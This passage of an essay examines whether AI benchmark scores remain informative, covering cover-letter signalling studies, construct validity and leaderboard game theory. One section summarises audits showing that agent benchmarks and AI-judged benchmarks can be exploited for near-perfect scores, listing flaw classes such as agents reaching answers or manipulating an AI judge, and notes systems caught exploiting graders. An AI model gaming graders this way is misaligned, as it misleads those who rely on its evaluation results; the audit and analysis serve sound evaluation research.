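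Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the letters worked much as Spence's model predicts. Making a letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. A given worker's letters scored higher when the worker spent longer on them. Among hired workers, those with more tailored letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

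By the spring of 2024, the value of a more tailored letter had fallen from $26 to $15, and tailoring no longer predicted a five-star finish. The estimated effect was about zero, and the margin of error ruled out an effect even a third as large as the old one. Yet the letters' scores varied more than before, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points instead of 3.0 on an 18-point scale. Benchmark scores can likewise vary widely without predicting which systems are more capable.

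The workers still differed. Time spent on an application predicted finishing the job with a five-star rating almost as well as before, but employers can't see that time. Among letters written with the platform's tool, those that took longer scored lower on tailoring.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the months around the tool's launch, using data on 5.8 million applications to about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Only some membership plans included the tool, so they could compare how letters changed for workers with and without access. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Access helped weaker writers most. A worker whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored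 than average gained less than half as much as the average worker.

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer to an applicant) fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. These figures measure how employers responded to letters. Galdin and Silbert's completion ratings are better evidence of how much the letters revealed about ability. The callback link fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it, so workers who didn't use the tool also benefited less from tailoring. Some of these workers may have used ChatGPT, whose stronger GPT-4 version had come out a month before the launch.

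Employers adjusted quickly. The callback link fell by about half among employers who had hired on the platform in the preceding months and by 28% among the rest. Employers also gave 22% more weight to a worker's reputation score, which Cui and colleagues suggest may favour established workers over newcomers. If readers stop trusting benchmarks and rely on a developer's reputation instead, new developers would presumably face a similar disadvantage.

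How much this harmed hiring is less clear. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to data from before ChatGPT and simulated a market where employers learn nothing from letters. In that market, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues saw no change in the share of jobs that led to a hire or to finished work, but those totals could stay the same even if different workers got the jobs. They also found that workers who spent longer editing the tool's draft won more jobs, though this is only a correlation, and over three quarters of the tool's letters went out within a minute of the click.

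### When assistance produces pooling

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* derives the conditions under which paid assistance makes capable and less capable senders look alike. Less capable senders save more effort with the tool, so they start using it at a lower level of quality. The single-crossing condition then fails over some range of quality, because a less capable sender with the tool can improve its work with less effort than a capable sender still working by hand.

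Suppose half of all senders are capable, and that, as in the earlier examples, a reputation is worth 60 and each point produced by hand costs a capable sender 1 and a less capable one 3. A tool costs 20 up front, and each point then costs the capable sender 0.4 and the less capable one 0.5, including the effort of checking the output. The less capable sender breaks even on the tool at 8 points, which cost 24 with or without it. The capable sender can produce 8 points by hand for 8, a cost advantage of 16. At about 33 points, where the capable sender also starts to use the tool, the advantage has shrunk to about 3. It doesn't return to 16 until both reach 160 points.

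Both types of sender will settle on the same score if two conditions hold:

cost of that score to a less capable sender ≤ πΔ

extra cost to a capable sender of standing out ≥ (1 − π)Δ

Here π is the share of senders who are capable and Δ is the value of being taken for capable, so both right-hand sides equal 30. The first condition makes the shared score worth reaching for a less capable sender, and it holds because 24 is below 30. The second makes a higher score not worthwhile for a capable sender, and it holds because going from 8 points to 160 would cost another 76 for a gain of 30. So everyone stops at 8, and readers learn nothing from the score. The second condition relies on a standard assumption that readers credit an unexpected score to a capable sender only if it widens the capable sender's cost advantage.

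If the joining fee is 30 instead of 20, the less capable sender breaks even at 12 points, which cost it 36. That is more than the 30 its reputation would be worth, so some less capable senders drop out. As they do, the shared score becomes better evidence of ability and therefore worth more. The process stops at partial pooling, with two thirds of the less capable senders remaining. A sender at the shared score then has a 60% chance of being capable, and the likelihood ratio is 1.5.

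The senders separate if each extra point with the tool costs the less capable sender more than 1, because the capable sender can then always improve at a lower cost. In the model, competition between providers of the same tool also restores separation, since it drives the joining fee to zero. Both senders then use the tool from the first point, at costs of 0.4 and 0.5 a point. But the model sets no maximum on quality, and a test marked out of 100 would still pool the senders at those costs, as in the earlier example.

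Evidence that AI is less able to supply, such as a supervised work trial, can help readers tell capable senders from less capable ones. Suppose the fee is 20 again, and readers also expect a trial that costs the less capable sender 10 and the capable one less than a third of that. The total cost to the less capable sender rises from 24 to 34, and a few drop out, but the chance that a sender at the shared signal is capable only rises from 50% to 57%. The two types don't separate until the trial costs the less capable sender 36, which brings its total cost to 60. A small amount of supervised testing may therefore end complete pooling without making the signal very informative.

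### Full marks without solving a task

Some AI benchmarks offer an easier shortcut than any writing tool. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, audited ten popular agent benchmarks, which test systems on multi-step tasks such as repairing a program or finding something on a website. Their auditor, BenchJack, is a coding agent that first maps how the benchmark runs and marks its tasks, then looks for flaws, and finally builds an exploit and runs it to see what it scores. To count, an exploit had to go through the official test procedure and use only the information and actions available to a system under test.

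BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. They included SWE-bench Verified, which asks systems to fix real software bugs, and Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. On the tenth, AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task, the exploit fell short of 90%. BenchJack reported 219 flaws, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight classes:

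- The agent and the marking program are not properly separated.
- The agent can reach the answers.
- The marking program runs code that the agent supplied.
- An AI judge is open to manipulation by the text it is judging.
- Text matching is loose enough to accept wrong answers.
- The marking rules reward something easier than the task.
- The marking program trusts results that the agent could have influenced.
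- The agent has permissions that the task doesn't require.

Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Flaws that affect every task do more harm to the score's value as a signal. Solving tasks takes effort on each one, and less capable systems need more effort for the harder ones. An exploit that works on every task has to be found only once, whether the benchmark has 17 tasks, like the smallest in the audit, or 5,030, like the largest. After that, any system can gain further marks with almost no effort, so the more capable system loses its advantage. This resembles Spence's case in which education comes only in large lumps.

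Wang and colleagues also had a second coding agent try to patch the benchmarks' flaws. The patches stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked again. The patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Repeated rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero within three rounds on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld.

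SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained easy to exploit after patching. Wang and colleagues blame basic design choices that small code changes can't undo, such as running the agent and the grading program in the same environment. Even a result of zero means only that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, and a more capable auditor might still find one.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed how little a high score from an AI judge could require. Zheng, Pang and colleagues entered "null models", programs that give the same answer to every question, in three benchmarks that used GPT-4 as the judge.

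| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified entry before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The null models had no ability, and a person reading their answers would have given them no credit. Zheng and colleagues prepared the answers without using the test questions, so keeping the questions secret would not have prevented the high scores. They did have to engineer the answers, since constant answers that merely sounded persuasive won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0.

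### The best of 27

Even if a test has no flaw to exploit, a developer can also raise its score by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A statistical model turns millions of these votes into a score for each AI model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 2 million comparisons and found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants under false names. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and Google had 10. LMArena did not require companies to publish the scores of the variants they dropped.

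Even if all 27 variants were equally good, their scores would differ, because each score depends on which visitors voted and what they asked. If this noise follows a normal distribution, the best of the 27 scores would on average be 2.0 standard deviations above the variants' true level. The best of 2 would be 0.6 above it, the best of 10 about 1.5 and the best of 50 about 2.25, so most of the increase comes from the first few variants.

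Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, since with margins of about 20 points either way, two identical models would finish at least 17 points apart roughly one time in four. But a developer can gain from noise alone by picking the higher score. Margins of that size imply a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high.

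The two sides disagree about how large the gain is in practice. Singh and colleagues report a gain of around 50 points for 20 variants in simulations, but about 100 points for 10 variants elsewhere in the same paper. LMArena replies that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The best of 50 scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies noise of about 5 points, half as much as in the experiment with identical copies. More votes per variant would produce that difference.

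LMArena also argues that testing variants helps developers find their best model. If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead reflects that difference. Suppose their true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise has the same standard deviation. The combined standard deviation is then about 14 points, and the top scorer among 27 variants will finish about 28 points above the average variant. On average, half of that lead comes from higher quality and the rest from luck.

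New votes gradually remove the luck from a score, because visitors who vote after the release had no part in the selection. Once half the votes are new, about half the inflation is gone. Under a policy dated September 2025, LMArena marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. This is a reasonable fix for the published score, but the software developer Simon Willison had a different objection to LMArena's first reply. He objected that companies can still withhold the scores of their other variants, which hides useful information about how well they are doing.

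If every developer published the best of 27, the ranking would survive. If only one does, with noise of 10 points, a model that is 10 points worse than its rival will on average appear 10 points better until fresh votes arrive. Singh and colleagues saw no private variants from academic laboratories and accuse LMArena of favouring a few companies. LMArena answers that any developer may test as many variants as its system can handle, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. Either way, the advantage goes to whoever can afford to produce many variants. (Both parties have an interest in the dispute. Several of the study's authors work for Cohere, which enters models in the Arena, and LMArena is defending its own leaderboard.)

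### From what is possible to what happens

BenchJack's exploits prove that a system with no relevant ability could get nearly full marks. They don't reveal how many of the high scores that developers report came about that way, and the likelihood ratio depends on that number. Suppose, as before, that capable systems pass a test 90% of the time and less capable ones 10% of the time when they take it honestly. If a share *f* of the less capable systems get a pass by faking it, their overall pass rate is

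0.1 + 0.9*f*

If 5% of the less capable systems fake a pass, their pass rate is 14.5% and the likelihood ratio of a pass is still 6.2. If half of them do, the ratio falls to 1.6. For their pass rate to reach 80%, as in the earlier example of a ruined test, 78% of them would have to fake a pass.

Evaluators have caught systems exploiting graders in real tests, and contamination raises scores without any exploit, so the share of inflated high scores is certainly above zero. But an audit that shows only which exploits are possible can't estimate that share. The cover-letter studies are stronger on this point because the researchers could see who had used the tool, and it was used in 17% of applications after the launch. However, freelancers' cover letters are very different from AI benchmarks, so the findings may not apply to them.

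A developer that exploits a benchmark also risks getting caught. Anyone who reads a null model's answers will see that they are all the same, and a developer that submitted one would lose more reputation than it could gain from the score. Selecting the best of several variants is much less risky, because each score is a real result and LMArena's rules allow private testing. Developers may therefore be least likely to use the most blatant ways of faking a score.

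Manipulation can even make a signal more informative. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, modelled people who change their behaviour to get a better decision from an algorithm, as borrowers do when a lender scores them on how they use their phones. If everyone can manipulate equally easily, all the scores shift by the same amount and the algorithm's predictions don't suffer. If some people find it easier for unrelated reasons, such as having more spare time, the predictions get worse. But in one simulation, where the people whom the algorithm was meant to pick out also found manipulation easier, its predictions improved. (Björkegren and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, which tested a prediction method designed to withstand manipulation. It did not test this result.)

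Suppose a more capable system would score 50 points without manipulation and a weaker one 40. If manipulation adds 30 points to the more capable system's score and 10 to the weaker one's, the gap grows from 10 points to 30.

On Freelancer.com the tool helped weaker writers most, which narrows the gap instead. Exploits could widen or narrow it. Finding a flaw in a marking program takes some coding skill, so a coding agent that discovers one during a test may well be more capable than an agent that doesn't. That stops being true once somebody publishes the exploit or a developer trains a weak model to use it. On a test of web navigation, a score earned this way would be evidence of coding skill, which is of little use to someone choosing a system to navigate websites.

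## The case that benchmarks do not measure what they name

A score can mislead even if nobody games the test and the marking is perfect. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, which reviews about 100 critical studies, describes an image model that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and most of the training images of collapsed lungs showed one, so the model had learned to spot the drain. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. A hospital would presumably want the model to find untreated patients, and the high score was a poor guide to whether it could.

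Critics argue that most benchmarks have a gap between the tasks they contain and the ability they are named for. When a model solves a benchmark's 500 problems, concluding that it can reason is an inference, and few benchmark makers collect the evidence needed to support it.

### An ability that nobody can observe

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as an attribute that people are assumed to have and that their test performance is assumed to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure.

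"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" uses as its main illustration a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on being told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. But if the test's author claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can answer that it may measure academic ambition. The author then needs further evidence, and it helps if the scores also correlate with other students' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale. Almost no correlation with career aims would count against the ambition theory.

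Cronbach and Meehl called the web of laws that ties a construct to observations and to other constructs a nomological network. A construct with few such ties has a vague meaning, so two people can disagree about whether a test measures it without either being wrong. If one uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and the other includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can persuade only one of them that a test measures aggressiveness. In AI, the terms "reasoning" and "safety" are vague in the same way.

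### Four kinds of evidence

A benchmark has content validity if its tasks fairly sample the ability it is meant to test. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that a benchmark built from AIME questions wouldn't predict how well a system handles larger numbers.

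Criterion validity requires test scores to agree with an outcome that the reader cares about, measured at the same time or later. Some benchmarks consist of professional exams, such as the bar exam for lawyers. Critics cited in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* object that lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions, and that such exams overemphasise what language models are good at. Answering these objections would require comparing models' exam scores with the quality of the legal work those models produce.

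Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability agree with each other. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Correlations between bias benchmarks were often near or below zero, as were those between benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, so a high rank on one benchmark often didn't predict a high rank on another of the same kind.

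A test has discriminant validity if it correlates less with tests of other things than with tests of the same thing. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes a question that says Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't reveal it. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model.

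### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark makers deal with these questions. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 that seemed to describe benchmarks of language models. They used a language model to narrow these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers chose 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

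| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Definition is contested (among those with a definition) | 47.8% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Takes at least some material from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Uses convenience sampling (whatever questions were easy to get) | 27.0% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing models | 16.0% |
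| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Multiplying the first two rows out, only about four in ten benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- Define the ability precisely, and measure its parts separately.
- Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
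- Sample questions that represent the whole range of the task.
- Disclose reused data, and compare results with those on the original.
- Check for contamination, and hold some questions back.
- Report uncertainty, and justify the number of questions.
- Study the errors, to see whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the ability.
- Explain why the tasks are good evidence of the ability.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K does well on several points, and they consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics. But its makers also present it as a way to probe reasoning, and say its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logic. Bean and colleagues would have liked to see how much each contributes.

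The review is limited as evidence against benchmarks. A paper that doesn't argue for its benchmark's validity may still contain a valid benchmark. The review also counts all 445 benchmarks equally, regardless of how widely they are used, and leaves out those that companies released without a conference paper. Where two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

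### Two reasoning tests and a reading test

A small example can show how a "reasoning" test ends up ranking models by something else. Suppose models differ in two unrelated abilities, reading and reasoning. Two benchmarks carry the name "reasoning", but they set long word problems. A third benchmark tests reading. If every quantity has a standard deviation of 1, the scores might be

reasoning test A = 0.7 × reading + 0.3 × reasoning + other influences

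reasoning test B = 0.7 × reading + 0.3 × reasoning + other influences

reading test = 0.9 × reading + other influences

where the other influences are unrelated from test to test. To get the correlation between two tests, multiply their weights on each shared ability and add the results:

A with B: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

A or B with the reading test: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63

The two reasoning tests correlate less with each other than each does with the reading test. Reading accounts for 49% of the variation in their scores (0.7 squared) and reasoning for 9% (0.3 squared). If one model is one standard deviation better at reading and its rival is two standard deviations better at reasoning, the first gains 0.7 standard deviations on each reasoning test and the rival gains 0.6. Both tests will therefore, on average, rank the worse reasoner higher.

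But an evaluator sees only the correlations, and a less worrying explanation fits them equally well. Suppose scores on all three tests depend on a single ability, with a weight of 0.76 in A and B and 0.83 in the reading test, which has more questions and therefore less noise. The correlations are again 0.58 and 0.63, but now the reasoning tests measure the same thing as the reading test, only less precisely. Cronbach and Meehl warned that when two tests of one construct disagree unexpectedly, the correlation alone cannot show whether the fault is in the first test, the second test or the construct.

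A fourth test, made up of logic puzzles with hardly any text, would help show whether there are two abilities or one. If there are two, and the puzzles have a weight of 0.8 on reasoning, they will correlate at 0.24 with A and B and at zero with the reading test. If there is only one, and the puzzles have the same weight on it, they will correlate at 0.61 with A and B and at 0.66 with the reading test.

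### The same pattern in real benchmarks

Desai and colleagues found something close to this in real data. For each pair of benchmarks, they tried to predict which questions a model would get right, first by giving each model one ability for both benchmarks and then by giving it a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities improved the predictions by an average of 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. By this measure, reasoning benchmarks had slightly less in common with each other than with knowledge benchmarks.

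The method can detect large differences. Some benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and others test whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Models that do well on the first kind tend to do badly on the second. Using separate abilities improved the predictions for these benchmarks by 0.062.

How benchmarks marked answers also affected how they ranked models. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues estimated that sharing a marking format (multiple choice, exact matching of free answers, or an AI judge) raised the correlation between two rankings by 0.275, while sharing a subject raised it by 0.138. When they grouped formats only by whether an AI judge marked the answers, sharing a format added 0.526 and the effect of subject disappeared. Similarly, rankings for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark agreed more than rankings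 for gender bias on different benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues assigned the subject labels themselves and did not control for the general ability that seems to raise models' scores on most tests. That ability could explain why knowledge and reasoning benchmarks agree so closely. If so, the benchmarks would still be useful for ranking models, but the labels "knowledge" and "reasoning" would add little information. For safety benchmarks, low agreement may reflect reasonable differences over what "bias" or "safety" means, in which case the problem is that benchmarks measuring different things share a label.

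### Putting numbers on construct validity

The equations for the reading and reasoning tests are a small latent factor model. In general form, it is

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

where *x* is a list of one system's scores, *f* its unobserved abilities, *L* the weight of each ability in each test, and *e* the error peculiar to each test. Researchers see only the scores and estimate the rest. If the tests are valid, tests of the same ability should have large weights on the same factor and small weights on the others.

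Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that factor analysis, which psychologists developed for people, does not account for the size of AI models. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so the general ability that factor analysis extracts may just reflect size. Scaling laws predict performance from size but do not account for measurement error. Ruan's observational scaling laws, for example, extract abilities by principal component analysis, which does not allow for errors specific to one test.

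Kearns's "structured capabilities" model combines the two. In it, an AI model's size influences its abilities, which influence its scores, with room for error in each test. Scores follow an S-shaped curve from the level of random guessing up to 100%. Kearns fitted it to Open LLM Leaderboard results for 4,395 models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them.

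In the ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. But a version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so most of the difference seems to come from the curve. Adding size improved two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity, though it worsened the measures of fit alone.

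Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities predict scores on new tasks, treating each of the 19 groups in turn as the new task. Kearns estimated abilities from the other 18 groups, used the lowest 80% of scores on the new task to learn how those scores depended on the abilities, and then predicted the top 20%.

| Method | Average squared error on the top scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
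| Principal components, as in Ruan | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). One task, working out when somebody could have done something, accounts for about 70% of the gap in average error. Without that task, the averages would be about 0.89 and 0.99.

The factors have plausible interpretations. The largest has its highest weights on counting and simple parsing, the next on tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgement, and the third on tasks that take several steps. But Kearns interpreted the factors only after the analysis had produced them. All 19 groups also came from one multiple-choice benchmark, so the results can't show whether the same abilities would appear in another format.

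*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends starting from theory instead. It takes a theory of human cognition, in which reasoning and working memory are correlated, and checks whether benchmark scores fit. A model with very high reasoning scores and very low working memory scores would contradict the theory. Kearns thinks such theories don't carry over, because language models and people are different cognitive systems. Kearns may well be right, but a theory that makes predictions in advance can at least be shown wrong, while an analyst can name almost any factor after seeing it.

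### Who chooses the tests

If a name such as "reasoning" fits many sets of tasks, it matters who picks the set. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, many benchmarks come from industry and concentrate on tasks with high commercial potential. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, and researchers at a handful of elite institutions introduced the dominant datasets. In one study, medical staff described what they wanted from AI, and no existing clinical benchmark covered the tasks they wanted most urgently.

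A benchmark can also become standard by accident, for instance by appearing in the same paper as a popular model. Researchers then have to report results on it to get published, even if another test would suit their work better. Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that this eventually changes the meaning of the ability being tested. Developers favour designs that score well, and researchers adopt definitions that fit the test, until the test defines the ability it is supposed to measure.

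*The Benchmark Trap* analyses this as a problem of justice, using concepts from the philosopher Iris Marion Young. Researchers everywhere work to raise scores, but rich companies are best placed to profit from the gains (exploitation). People who lack computing power or work on less widely used languages get little recognition (marginalisation). Skilled researchers compete under rules they cannot change, and users have to take the results on trust (powerlessness). One group's idea of a good answer is treated as a neutral standard (cultural imperialism). No single actor created this system, but the paper calls the injustice avoidable because the most powerful companies could change the system.

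Its main example of misused influence is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for its creation, but neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI, which built it, disclosed this until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record score. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. These facts are a good reason to want independent tests, but they don't show that the problems fail to measure mathematical ability.

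The paper's evidence on content is more relevant to validity. An analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks found that several had too many questions about men and Western places. A "knowledge" test built from such questions misrepresents what a model knows about the rest of the world. *The Benchmark Trap* recommends repeated local tests for specific uses, with the people affected taking part. These tests would fit their purpose better, but they would be harder to compare across models and would need funding. *The Benchmark Ceiling* says benchmarks already get too little investment because they are a public good.

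### Whether a buyer needs the right name

A buyer choosing between two systems may not care what a benchmark measures, as long as the better system usually scores higher. Cronbach and Meehl accepted this reasoning for some purposes. They noted that an employer has no interest in whether workers can arrange blocks, but a block test may still predict something the employer does care about.

In the example with two abilities, suppose a job needs reading and reasoning in the same proportions as reasoning test A. If abilities and scores follow normal distributions, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen models will be better at the job about 78% of the time, even though "reasoning" is a poor name for what the test measures. If the job needs only reasoning, the higher scorer on the same test will be better at it 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

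The buyer's reply therefore works when somebody has already checked the test against the same kind of job, but often nobody has. Cronbach and Meehl observed that a counsellor usually has to predict behaviour in new situations, for which no correlation exists, and so must rely on an idea of what the test measures. Someone buying a new model for a new use is in a similar position. An overall score may also hide differences that matter to the buyer. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites evidence that models with identical overall scores can have very different strengths and weaknesses.

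The reply is harder to defend for safety benchmarks, because a misleading name can lead a buyer to choose the wrong test. A company that wants to avoid discriminating against customers might pick the model with the highest BBQ accuracy and get the best reasoner instead of the least biased model. A regulator may need to know whether a system is safe enough to release, which even a perfect ranking can't show, because every system on the list might be unsafe.

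Even a verified correlation may weaken once job applicants practise with blocks. An employer who knows that the test worked because it measured spatial skill can then switch to another test of that skill, but one who knows only the correlation has to start again.

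## The case that the rules of the test can keep scores informative

If job applicants start practising for a block test, the employer can give them all the same week of practice before testing them. Practising at home then makes less difference to the results, so applicants have less reason to do it. Some researchers want evaluators to give AI models the same preparation before testing, too. As Chen and colleagues put it, "benchmark design is also incentive design". These researchers blame uninformative scores on the usual rules, which let each developer decide how much to prepare and reward whoever scores highest.

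An evaluator can weaken the incentive to prepare for the test by making an undeserved lead harder to gain, which is the purpose of equal training. People who act on the scores can also weaken it by reacting less strongly to them, so that a lead brings less benefit.

### A game between an evaluator and developers

Chen and colleagues model a leaderboard as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond. The evaluator leads by announcing the rules of the test, and the developers then decide simultaneously how much to prepare their models for it.

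A model with ability θ and preparation *e* gets the score *v*(θ, *e*). Preparation means training that helps on this benchmark in particular, and one can measure it in training steps. Each developer's payoff is

payoff = reward for its rank − cost of its preparation

A higher rank never brings a smaller reward. The developers know each other's abilities, but the evaluator sees only their scores. It wants the ranking to match the developers' order of ability, at the lowest cost to itself.

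Chen and colleagues make three assumptions about scores:

- With equal preparation, a more capable model scores higher.
- Each additional step of preparation helps less than the one before, and scores eventually level off.
- The extra preparation that a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises.

The third assumption is the single-crossing condition. It would hold, for example, if the stronger model needed 10 steps to reach 70% and 40 to reach 80%, while the weaker one needed 30 and 90. The weaker model's disadvantage then grows from 20 steps to 50. Chen and colleagues also assume that each additional step of preparation takes at least as many resources as the one before.

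### Why a stable ranking is a correct one

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no developer could do better by changing its own preparation while the others keep theirs. Chen and colleagues prove that in any stable outcome, a weaker model cannot rank above a stronger one.

With the numbers above, suppose the weaker model has reached 80% and the stronger one has stopped at 70%. The stronger model's developer could reach 80% with 30 more steps, and the weaker model's developer could save 60 steps by dropping back to 70%. The first will want to raise its score if the higher rank is worth more than 30 steps, and the second will want to drop back if it is worth less than 60. At least one of these conditions always holds, so the outcome is not stable.

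The same assumptions imply that nobody prepares in a stable outcome. The developer in last place gets the last-place reward however little it spends, so it spends nothing. The developer just above it is then ahead without preparing, so it spends nothing either, and the same reasoning applies all the way up the leaderboard. (This requires a rule that breaks ties in favour of the more capable model.)

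### When overtaking pays

Such an outcome exists only if overtaking doesn't pay. For every pair of neighbours on the leaderboard, it requires

cost of overtaking the model above ≥ extra reward for the higher rank

Checking only neighbours is enough, because under these assumptions a jump of two places costs at least as much as the two single steps combined.

Suppose model A scores 60 without preparation and model B scores 50. Either developer needs 2 units of resources to raise its score by one point, and first place is worth 60 units more than second. B's developer can take the lead with just over 20 units, so it does. A's developer then uses a little to retake the lead. They keep overtaking each other until B's developer would need more than 60 units to lead, and it stops preparing. A's developer then has no reason to prepare either, so B's developer can again take the lead with just over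 20 units. If first place were worth only 15 units more than second, B's developer would never have started preparing.

Large differences in reward between neighbouring ranks therefore make a leaderboard unstable. Chen and colleagues' theorem implies this, although they write at one point that flat rewards cause the race. The pressure is greatest at the top if only the top model earns anything, and around tenth place if the top ten all earn the same. Rewards that decline gradually create less pressure everywhere. Small differences in ability also make a leaderboard unstable, because overtaking then takes little effort. Chen and colleagues expect this on saturated benchmarks and on new ones so hard that every model does badly.

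Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that current benchmarks have no stable outcome, but their theorem shows this only for benchmarks on which some developer can overtake its neighbour for less than the reward. They did not measure what a rank is worth to a developer. The condition seems likely to hold for the top places on a famous leaderboard, but less likely for thirtieth place.

The theorem also covers only outcomes in which every developer chooses a fixed amount of preparation. Developers could instead choose it at random. The example with A and B has a stable outcome of this kind, in which each developer skips preparation a third of the time and otherwise aims for a score chosen at random between 60 and 80. The weaker model then finishes first 44% of the time, and the likelihood ratio of finishing first is only 1.25. So the ranking can still carry some information when no fixed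 outcome is stable, though in this example it carries little.

### Equal training before the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed training every model on the same task data before scoring it, to correct for unequal preparation. Chen and colleagues study this procedure, called tune-before-test, as a rule the evaluator announces in advance. If the evaluator gives every model Δ steps of training, a model that already has *e* steps from its developer scores *v*(θ, Δ + *e*).

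The shared training moves all models to the flatter part of their learning curves, where a developer's earlier preparation matters less and additional preparation gains fewer points. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, more shared training never makes overtaking easier. With enough shared training, overtaking is not worth the effort, so if no developer prepares privately, none has a reason to start.

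They illustrate the size of the effect with a learning curve from research on how models scale:

log-odds of score = α + β × log(1 + steps)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer (after rescaling to the model's lowest and highest attainable scores). α is the model's starting level and β is how much it gains from training. If a stronger and a weaker model have the same lowest and highest attainable scores, the number of extra steps that the weaker one needs to catch up is

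*k*(1 + Δ)^(β of stronger / β of weaker) − (1 + Δ)

where *k* is one more than the number of steps it would need without shared training. Suppose it would need 9, so *k* is 10.

| Shared training steps | Stronger model gains twice as much from training | Both gain equally | Weaker model gains twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
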